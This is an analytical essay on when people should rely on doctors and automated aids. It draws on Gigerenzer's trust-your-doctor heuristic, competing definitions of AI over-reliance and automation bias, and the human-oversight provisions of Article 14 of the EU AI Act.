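Patients given a doctor's recommendation, like pilots facing a warning light, must decide whether to act on advice that is hard to check. Many follow a simple rule: do what the doctor recommends. Odette Wegwarth and Gerd Gigerenzer discussed this rule in a 2013 chapter, "Trust-your-doctor: A simple heuristic in need of a proper social environment" (listed on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's page *Odette Wegwarth*). Gigerenzer is the best-known defender of simple rules, but he defends this one only under certain conditions.

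### When following the doctor serves the patient

Even people trained to weigh pros and cons use the rule. In a survey of more than 100 American economists, 66% said they had not weighed the pros and cons of PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer, and had simply followed their doctor's advice. In *Health locus of control in cancer patient and oncologist decision-making*, an exploratory interview study, half the patients said they trusted their oncologist implicitly. One patient explained that doctors learn from treating many others, and another lacked the strength to look for a different doctor. Both are sensible things to consider, since the first concerns the doctor's record and the second the effort of checking.

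According to Gigerenzer, the trust-your-doctor rule serves patients well if three conditions hold: doctors understand medical statistics, they do not choose tests or treatments to protect themselves from lawsuits (defensive medicine), and they have no conflicts of interest, such as earning money from a particular treatment. He and his colleagues think that none of these conditions holds in American health care.

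The best evidence concerns statistics. Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. They told them that 1% of women have cancer, that the test detects 90% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. By Bayes' rule, the chance is roughly one in ten, but 60% of the gynaecologists put it at eight or nine in ten, and 18% put it at one in a hundred. After they learned to think in numbers of women instead of percentages, 87% answered correctly. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) reports that an hour of such teaching was enough for almost all of the about 1,000 gynaecologists he has taught.

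Defensive medicine can make advice useless even if the doctor understands the statistics. If she can be sued for leaving out a test but not for ordering an unnecessary one, she has a reason to recommend the test to everyone. A patient then learns nothing about his own case from her recommendation. The maker of an alarm may have a similar incentive if customers complain more about missed fires than about false alarms.

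Gigerenzer and Gray (2020), in *Launching the Century of the Patient*, include biased research funding, biased patient pamphlets, conflicts of interest and defensive medicine among seven "sins" of the health system. These flaws show how advice can go wrong, but we would also need to know how often they change what doctors recommend.

Even if doctors often give bad advice, patients may do worse without it. Gigerenzer and Gray think that most patients don't understand the evidence either. Whether patients should rely on their doctors therefore depends on whether they have a better alternative. Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, surveyed 897 Germans and found that evidence-based information about cancer screening halved the influence of doctors' recommendations that were not based on evidence. Such information may also weaken the influence of good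 advice.

In *Patient Information*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, the researchers ask readers not to take it as a general call to mistrust doctors. Mistrust may also do harm. Fritz and Holton (2018) argue in *Too much medicine* that a lack of trust is a significant reason why doctors order more and more tests and treat patients more readily. Brown's position in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* is close to Gigerenzer's. She thinks that depending on experts does not in itself threaten patients' autonomy, but that doctors' expertise is likely to be deficient in several ways.

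### Four questions about an automated aid

The conditions for trusting a doctor suggest what to ask about an automated aid. A doctor's competence corresponds to the aid's track record, which has to cover the kind of case at hand. If someone independent has measured that record, it will also reflect any harm from the maker's incentives. Users need feedback to notice when the record gets worse, and a past record is a good guide only if conditions stay much the same. Whether to rely on the aid without checking also depends on how much time and effort a check takes.

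The table applies these questions to a navigation app that a commuter uses every morning and to the Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital warning system that missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

| Question | App on a daily commute | Sepsis model on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Is its record known for this kind of case? | Yes, from many trips on the same roads | Not when hospitals adopted it; poor once researchers measured it |
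| Does the user find out when it is wrong? | Mostly, from her arrival time | Not always, since a patient may fall ill after the nurse's shift |
| Is the environment stable? | Mostly, apart from closures and storms | Less so, since patients and treatments differ between hospitals |
| What does checking cost? | More than the delays it would prevent | Little compared with a missed case |

Suppose, for illustration, that the commuter has followed the app on 100 mornings and had five bad delays. By Laplace's rule, the chance of another tomorrow is 6/102, or about 6%. If a bad delay adds 20 minutes, a check that prevented every one would save her about 1.2 minutes a morning on average. Listening to the traffic report takes two minutes, so she saves time by following the app without checking. Her feedback is limited, though, because she never learns how long the other road would have taken.

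The sepsis model fails the test. Its published results imply that among 1,000 hospital stays, about 65 patients have sepsis and the model raises about 180 alerts, of which 21 are correct. It misses the other 44 cases, which are among the 820 patients without an alert. The chance of sepsis is 6.5% for the average patient and 5.4% for a patient without an alert, so a nurse who treats no alert as an all-clear is badly mistaken. If ten minutes of extra checks on each of the 820 patients found all 44 cases, each case would take about three hours of staff time to find, which seems well worth it for a life-threatening illness.

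An aid can meet the conditions for sound trust in one use but not in another. The commuter's experience with her app is on paved roads she knows, so it would have been a poor guide to whether she should trust the app on the dirt road near Denver on the day it rained.

### Stable worlds and the turkey

Gigerenzer distinguishes "small worlds", in which people know every possible outcome and its consequences, from "large worlds", in which they don't. Roulette is an example of a small world, and planning a war is an example of a large one. He thinks that probability theory suits small worlds and that people often need simple rules in large ones. In an interview with The Psychologist, he gives whom to trust as an example of a decision for which we don't know all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities.

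He also points out that Bayes' rule needs a stable world, so that the past provides reliable starting probabilities. People who apply it where things can change suddenly risk the "turkey illusion", a term he takes from Nassim Taleb. If a farmer has fed a turkey every day for 100 days, Laplace's rule puts the chance of it being fed the next day at 101/102, or about 99%. The turkey has the most reason for confidence on the day before Thanksgiving, when the farmer kills it.

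A program that learns from past cases can go wrong in the same way, and so can a person who learns from the program's past performance. The radiologists who saw ten correct AI ratings, followed by 40 of which 12 were wrong, were in the turkey's position. Laplace's rule gave them good reason to trust the AI only on the assumption that its chance of error would stay the same. The break-even error shares calculated for the flight task and other experiments depend on a similar assumption, because an aid's error share may be well below break-even this year but above it after its software or surroundings change.

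Gigerenzer reports that on some data sets, take-the-best and simple decision trees predicted as well as complex machine-learning methods, or better. This gives some reason to use simple rules and not to assume that a complex program is better, but it doesn't show that "follow the computer" is a good rule.

Gigerenzer is wary of that rule. Gigerenzer (2025), an excerpt in *From the Page* from his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, criticises the idea that AI will tell us what to do and we should simply follow. He calls for "healthily critical citizens" who want to keep control of their lives. In a note, he quotes Kahneman as saying "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". Gigerenzer is therefore more suspicious of machines than Kahneman, even though he defends mental shortcuts and Kahneman made their errors famous. However, the excerpt is about companies and governments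 that steer people with algorithms, and one can share his worry about them and still think a pilot should usually act on a fire warning.

### Whether any behaviour could count as adaptive

A sceptic may object that with so many conditions to choose from, one can make almost any behaviour look sensible afterwards without having predicted it. In the life-support experiments, students who had once seen the aid fail kept checking nearly everything, even after their trust had recovered. This looks adaptive because checking took little effort and mistakes could be fatal. Stopping would also have looked adaptive, because the aid had been right 20 times in a row.

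A way of judging is accurate only relative to some environment, and Samuels, Stich and Bishop note in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that the range of environments to choose from is indefinitely wide. They distinguish the information a mental mechanism evolved to process from the information it processes today. If pilots do badly with cockpit computers, a defender of their judgment can always suggest that their habits suited an earlier environment, such as a small group in which most advice came from relatives. Even if that is true, it doesn't help pilots use the computers they have now.

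Gigerenzer makes a similar complaint about his opponents, objecting that heuristics such as representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) are too vague because nobody has specified when people use them or how they work. Kahneman and Tversky replied that experiments can test such heuristics without a formal model. Gigerenzer also criticises economists' utility models because they are consistent with all sorts of behaviour but few of them predict it. His own side's claims should meet the same standard. To show that a behaviour is ecologically rational, researchers should write the rule down as definite steps, measure the environment in which people use it, and compare it with a competing rule on new cases.

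They have sometimes done so. For example, they showed that when cue weights fall exponentially (1, ½, ¼ and so on), no model that adds up weighted cues can predict better than take-the-best. Another example is a rule that limits one type of antibiotic for children with pneumonia to those over three who have had a fever for more than two days. It caught 72% of the relevant cases, compared with 75% for a regression-based scoring system. This was a real test because the simple rule could have done much worse.

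A rule can fit observed behaviour without describing how people decide. Dhami and Harries compared a simple decision tree with a regression model as explanations of how general practitioners prescribed lipid-lowering drugs. Both fitted equally well, so the fit could not show which was closer to the doctors' thinking.

### Trying out some rules on the flight task

Experiments on automation rarely go this far, but Skitka's results from the flight task allow a rough attempt. The table shows how many errors a student would make under three rules. A student who copies the aid follows its directives and does nothing when it gives none. A student who puts the aid first also follows its directives, but watches the gauges and map when it gives none. This is a version of take-the-best in which the student stops looking once the aid gives an answer.

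| Rule | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Unannounced events missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the aid | 6 | 6 |
| Put the aid first | 6 | 0 |
| Check everything | 0 | 0 |
| What the students did on average | 3.92 | 2.44 |

No single rule fits the averages in the last row, but a mixture matches them exactly if 41% of students copied the aid, 25% put it first and the rest checked everything. This is weak evidence for the mixture, because some choice of percentages would match any averages with at least as many errors in the first column as in the second. If each student had stuck to one rule, about 14 of the 39 whose commission errors Skitka reports would have followed no wrong directives. Only one student followed none, so the mixture is wrong, and most students must have checked some directives and not others.

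The results also count against the idea that students saved effort by checking only where it prevented the most errors for the time spent. By the rough estimates given earlier, preventing a commission error took 48 seconds of checking and preventing an omission error took 164. Students who checked this way should therefore have caught a larger share of the wrong directives than of the missed alerts, but they caught 35% of the wrong directives and 59% of the missed alerts. We would expect this if some of them stopped looking once the aid had given an answer. But students may also have noticed a gauge in the red without deliberately checking it, in which case catching missed alerts took less effort than the estimate suggests.

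Other studies meet parts of the standard. Alberdi and colleagues describe two rational ways of relying on mammogram prompts clearly enough to be tested, but the mammogram trials did not record how long readers searched each film. The Swedish screening trial measured how well AI works in ordinary use but did not test any rule that individual radiologists might follow. Manzey and colleagues collected the kind of data needed to compare rules by recording which readings students opened, but they used it mainly to find out why students followed wrong advice.

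Without such comparisons, the claim that people rely on automation adaptively is only a plausible hypothesis, and much the same is true of the claim that a bias explains their errors. One can't predict from Mosier and Skitka's definition when people will stop at the automated cue and when they will look further.

### How much the two camps disagree

Samuels and colleagues argue that the wider dispute over human rationality is largely an illusion. They separate core claims from rhetoric in both Kahneman and Tversky's tradition and evolutionary psychology, in which they include Gigerenzer. The core claim of Kahneman and Tversky's tradition is that people often break the rules of probability because they rely on heuristics. That of evolutionary psychology is that people often reason well, especially when they get information in a suitable form. Both claims can be true, and the conflict comes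 from exaggerations, such as that people are blind to probability or that there is no need to worry about irrationality.

Their best argument starts from the critics' own success in improving people's reasoning. In a 1978 study, staff and students at Harvard Medical School considered a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives false alarms for 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is about 2%. Only 18% of those asked gave roughly that answer, and 45% said 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby put the problem in terms of numbers of people, 76% of their participants got it right. The critics count this as an improvement, so they must accept that the earlier answers were worse. As Samuels and colleagues put it, "If it ain't broken you can't fix it". The same argument applies to the gynaecologists whom Gigerenzer taught.

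Gigerenzer replies that Samuels and colleagues "missed the very point". In his view, they treat the dispute as being about how far people fall short of a standard, when it is about what the standard should be. *Rationality wars epistemological boundaries and the limits of reductionism*, a later article, also finds that the two sides understand rationality in fundamentally different ways. But Gigerenzer's reply is a little unfair, because Samuels and colleagues do list some remaining disputes about standards, including whether the textbook problems have only one right answer and whether it makes sense to speak of the probability of a single event.

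People can agree that many patients follow bad advice from their doctors and still disagree about what is at fault. Someone who calls this a bias will probably want patients to be less trusting. Gigerenzer thinks the trust-your-doctor rule doesn't suit the health system, so he wants to improve doctors' training as well as give patients better information.

The argument that the camps largely agree is even stronger for automation, because whether a gauge is in the red doesn't depend on anyone's view of probability. Both camps can accept the results of the flight task, including the students' errors and their better total score with the aid. The remaining disagreement, as Gigerenzer maintains, is about standards, especially how much checking it is reasonable to expect of people.

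## How research and the EU AI Act define over-reliance

By the most common standard in experiments on AI advice, a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Every acceptance of wrong advice therefore counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI. Thirteen reported over-reliance in this sense, and eight reported under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. By this standard, a person can over-rely even if she follows the best policy available to her.

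### When the best policy counts as over-reliance

Suppose a user answering yes-or-no questions alone is right 70% of the time. Her aid is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and she can't tell its good advice from its bad. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 63, only the aid is right on 27, only the user is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3.

| What she does when they disagree | Right answers | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
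|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 80 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 | 3 | 27 |

If she always follows the aid, she over-relies in 10% of cases by the common standard. No other policy would give her more right answers, because the aid is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements and she doesn't know which 27. If she ignored the aid, her over-reliance would fall to 3%, and an experimenter who measured only over-reliance would think she had improved, but she would get 20 fewer answers right.

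Raees and Papangelis accept this verdict. They grant that people may perform better by following every suggestion of an accurate system, but write that "this is not appropriate, as users are merely complying with the system". Their objection is reasonable if the user could learn to recognise bad advice, or if the system might get worse without her noticing, but otherwise they are asking for a skill she doesn't have.

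Ten of the 22 studies used measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which take account of what people would have answered alone. Participants answer first, then see the advice and may change their minds. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer when the AI is wrong. The user in the example scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Both measures leave out the three questions that she and the aid both got wrong, so errors she would have made anyway are not attributed to the aid. Her score of 0% still looks like a failing, although she could raise it only by giving up more right answers than she gained.

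Two other studies examined whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or detrimental. In their scheme, switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "beneficial over-reliance", although it counts as appropriate reliance under the common standard.

### Grading the strategy instead of the outcome

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the common standard outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient was unlucky. They also point out that identical cases can be classified differently under this standard. Suppose two loan applicants have the same details, the AI predicts that both will repay, and only one does. A loan officer who accepts both predictions has relied appropriately on one and over-relied on the other, though she had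 no way to tell the applicants apart.

They propose strategy-graded reliance instead, which says a person should accept advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. By this standard, the user in the example relies appropriately every time. Critics of the word "bias" need this standard, which is close to what the mammogram researchers called normative reliance.

It doesn't specify what information people should base the expectation on. If they consider only past performance, they will always follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever has the better record, so they can never do better than both would alone. They can do better if they also consider the case at hand. Experienced photographers, for instance, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. People can also consider the advice itself. If an AI seldom raises false alarms,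 for example, they can accept its positive findings and scrutinise its negative ones.

In the flight task, whether a student relied too much on the aid depends on which information the student should have used. Given the aid's record and the students' own, following the aid was appropriate, but a student who used the gauges and map would have had no reason to follow a wrong directive. Judging students by their strategy removes the effect of luck, but someone still has to decide which instruments they should have checked, and that depends on how much effort checking takes.

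Fok and Weld think people can seldom check an AI's answer easily. One exception is whether a maze has a way out, because the AI can draw a path for people to follow. They list 29 comparisons of people working with AI explanations. In all five where the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but the advice worked well without the explanation too. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed checking, so the difference between the two groups may be a little less clear-cut than it looks. Still, it seems common for users to be unable to tell good advice from bad.

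Fok and Weld also show that outcome-graded reliance is a poor measure of performance. If Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, and both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time but lets them see when it is right, Avery will get 82% right and Blake 55%. Both will still have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld would prefer that researchers measure overall performance.

### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

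*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an apparent contradiction in research on AI advice. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who use the common definition of over-reliance, accepting wrong advice, often find that it is the main cause of this shortfall.

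To resolve this, Guo and colleagues count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. A person's reliance level is the share of these in which she goes with the AI. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and judges the odds perfectly. If her reliance level is above the ideal one, she over-relies. They then divide her shortfall into two parts:

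reliance loss = (ideal score − best possible score at her reliance level) / (ideal score − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best possible score at her reliance level − her score) / (ideal score − baseline)

The baseline is the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better. Discrimination loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Under these formulas, whether the user with the 90% aid over-relies depends on what the ideal decision-maker can see. If nothing in the questions shows who is right, the ideal decision-maker also follows the aid every time and scores 90, so she loses nothing. If clues settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker scores 97 and follows the aid in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%. Her reliance level is 100%, so she over-relies. Nobody who always follows the aid can score more than 90, so her whole seven-point shortfall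 is a reliance loss.

Suppose she now reduces her reliance to the ideal 79% but still can't read the clues, so she chooses at random when to follow:

63 + 27 × (27/34) + 7 × (7/34) = 85.9

She no longer over-relies, and her reliance loss is zero, but she gets four fewer questions right. The ideal level suits only someone who can tell the cases apart as well as the ideal decision-maker can. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues set a very demanding standard by assuming that the details of each case are enough to determine who is right. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

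Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments supports the critics more. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations led them to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have helped. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's verdict, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

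### Two philosophical accounts of bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Perica Jovchevski, Stefan Buijsman and Mark Neerincx describe two ways philosophers use the word "bias". On the functional account, a bias is an assumption, not drawn from the evidence, that narrows the possibilities so that a person can reach a conclusion from incomplete information. Such biases are neutral and may be indispensable. On the norm-theoretic account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as a norm of rationality or morality.

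Gigerenzer could agree that "trust the computer" is a bias in the functional sense, since he argues that a rule with some statistical bias can predict better than one without. In the norm-theoretic sense, "bias" is a criticism, and whoever uses it has to specify the norm. Someone who follows an aid without looking further violates a norm of vigilance but may satisfy a norm of accuracy.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose a standard that depends partly on effort. For them, failing to consult contrary evidence counts as weak automation bias only if the evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise could have recognised the conflict and that neither an unreasonable workload nor a poor design made checking too hard. By this standard, the flight students' commission errors are a clearer case of bias than their omission errors, which took constant watching to avoid.

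Strong automation bias means following the aid despite having seen contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own earlier assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias, which is 7% of the 560.

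But the experts did the same thing in all 67 cases, so this is outcome grading again. A split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance, and it doesn't show that deferring made the experts less accurate. By the same method, the user with the 90% aid would show strong automation bias in 7% of cases, although deferring gains her 27 right answers and loses her only 7.

A reviewer of the article similarly objected that people who lack confidence in their own judgment may defer rationally. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is irrelevant, because trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. But by that test, the user who always follows the better aid seems to trust it about the right amount.

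Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but an AI rates her as high-risk. He knows the AI's training data included too few people with incomes like hers, yet he follows its rating because its general record is good. He would be at fault under strategy grading too, since he has a specific reason to doubt that the record covers this case.

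They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who thought their partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI advised it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This suggests that the players deferred to AI in particular. In the experiment with physicians cited by Sánchez, by contrast, wrong advice did similar harm whichever source it was attributed to. But to say whether the players deferred too much, one would need to know how good the AI was and how good they thought it was.

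### Whether deferring is wrong when it is more accurate

Jovchevski and colleagues object to deferring to a machine when a person has evidence that its answer is wrong. In one of their examples, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign, but the radiologist sees irregular edges and knows that the patient smoked heavily. She judges that the nodule probably isn't benign, yet discharges the patient because she trusts the system over her own judgment. They allow that deferring may be rational when the machine is much better than people at a task and people can't check its answers.

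They argue that she is not acting autonomously, because she is acting against her own belief. They admit that this argument fails if she is unsure and trusts the system more than herself. In that case, they consider whether she can still revise her trust. If she keeps deferring as the system's errors accumulate, she may no longer be using that ability. They add that institutions can discourage people from seeing themselves as entitled to decide, for instance by requiring a long justification every time someone departs from the system's advice.

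Their moral argument concerns decisions with grave consequences. A person is put in charge so that someone takes responsibility for judging each case on its merits, so she should be able to justify her decision with reasons that bear on that case. The system's general reliability is a reason to trust it, but they think it isn't enough by itself.

This argument is much weaker when deferring is more accurate. Suppose the system is right 79% of the time when it and the radiologist disagree, as in the example of the yes-or-no questions. Once she takes this into account, she should believe the nodule is probably benign, so her belief and her action no longer conflict. The system's record in such disagreements is also a reason that bears on this patient, just as a history of smoking is because doctors have seen what happened to other patients who smoked. A patient might well prefer a doctor who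 uses the record to one who insists on her own less accurate judgment.

The radiologist should still not discharge the patient, because a 21% chance of cancer is enough to justify a follow-up scan. Her mistake is ignoring the stakes, and it would be the same mistake if the 21% were her own estimate. She also needs to know how accurate the system is when it contradicts signs like these, because it may be much less accurate in those cases than it is overall.

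The moral argument is stronger where people are owed something besides an accurate answer. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which some philosophers hold that respect for human dignity requires a person to judge whether to kill. If they are right, a machine's greater accuracy doesn't justify leaving the judgment to it. But a person who left the judgment to the machine would be failing in a duty of her role, which is a different fault from misjudging the machine's reliability.

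### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of certain products and many systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers (the companies that develop these systems) must enable human overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that they know of no earlier EU law that names one.

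The duty does not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The provision places the duty on providers and does not forbid overseers from following an AI's advice. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to make overseers aware of this bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes.

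The Act's phrase "automatically relying or over-relying" suggests that reliance can count as automation bias without being excessive. Read literally, it covers the user who always follows her 90%-accurate aid. Merely knowing about this tendency does her no harm, but it could if it led her to reject good advice.

### What Laux and Ruschemeier criticise

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act puts too much responsibility on providers. A provider controls the system's design and instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles and how much training she gets. They also argue that the provider's measures have to work, because the Act demands effective oversight, though providers may try to meet the duty by just printing a warning. Information may not be enough, since the training in Skitka's second study reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

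To be safe, a provider might also encourage overseers to reject the AI's advice too often. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act seems to treat this as the lesser evil, since it doesn't mention algorithm aversion, people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when it is more accurate. But the resulting errors would harm deployers and possibly the people affected by the decisions. If a warning made the user with the 90% aid keep her own answer in half of all disagreements, she would get ten more questions wrong out of every 100.

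The duty will be difficult to enforce because a court usually considers one decision or a few, which is rarely enough to show a bias, as with the driver on the muddy road. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps for signs that overseers weren't paying attention.

A court may not know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI that selects job candidates for interview. Its provider counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result counts as unfair, but interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts this result may have relied on the AI too much, or may have reasonably judged the process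 fair. Judging the overseer by the outcome doesn't work when people disagree about the right outcome. Judging the overseer's strategy for relying on the AI works little better, because nobody can say how often the AI has been right.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide by its own assessment that a system isn't high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Article 14 then doesn't apply, even though people may still defer to the system.

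EU data protection law may treat deference more strictly. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about credit scores from the company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision rested decisively on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise and knew about automation bias. A lender who always follows an accurate score might therefore be making automated decisions under the law, even if her policy is sensible.

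They recommend that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Ideally, each oversight arrangement would be tested experimentally for this bias, but they doubt that legislators will want to require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

### The Safety Report's narrower wording

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias more narrowly than the AI Act does, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The table applies the definitions to the user with the 90% aid and to a student in the flight task who followed a wrong directive without looking at the gauges.

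| Definition | User who always follows the 90% aid | Student who did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome grading | Over-relies in 10% of cases | Over-relies |
| Strategy grading | Relies appropriately | Depends on whether she should have looked |
| Weak automation bias | No, if she had nothing else to consult | Yes |
| Strong automation bias | In 7% of cases, if counted as for the pathology experts | No |
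| AI Act | Yes, if relying automatically is enough | Yes |
| Safety Report | No, because her reliance isn't excessive | No, if read literally |

The last entry is odd because a student who never saw the gauges can't have discounted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is evidently meant to include such cases, since it cites omission errors as examples and explains that people may overlook signs of an error. It also describes a similar pattern in a study where a chatbot's help with writing shifted people's opinions towards its own, although there was no right answer.

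It mentions "reliance drills" as a possible remedy, which employers could use to monitor whether staff rely on AI too much. It also warns that forcing people to work without AI may lose some of its benefits. Like an experiment, a drill needs a definition of over-reliance. If employers planted errors and failed everyone who accepted one, they would fail the user with the 90% aid, who could pass only by trusting her own judgment, which is worse than the aid's.
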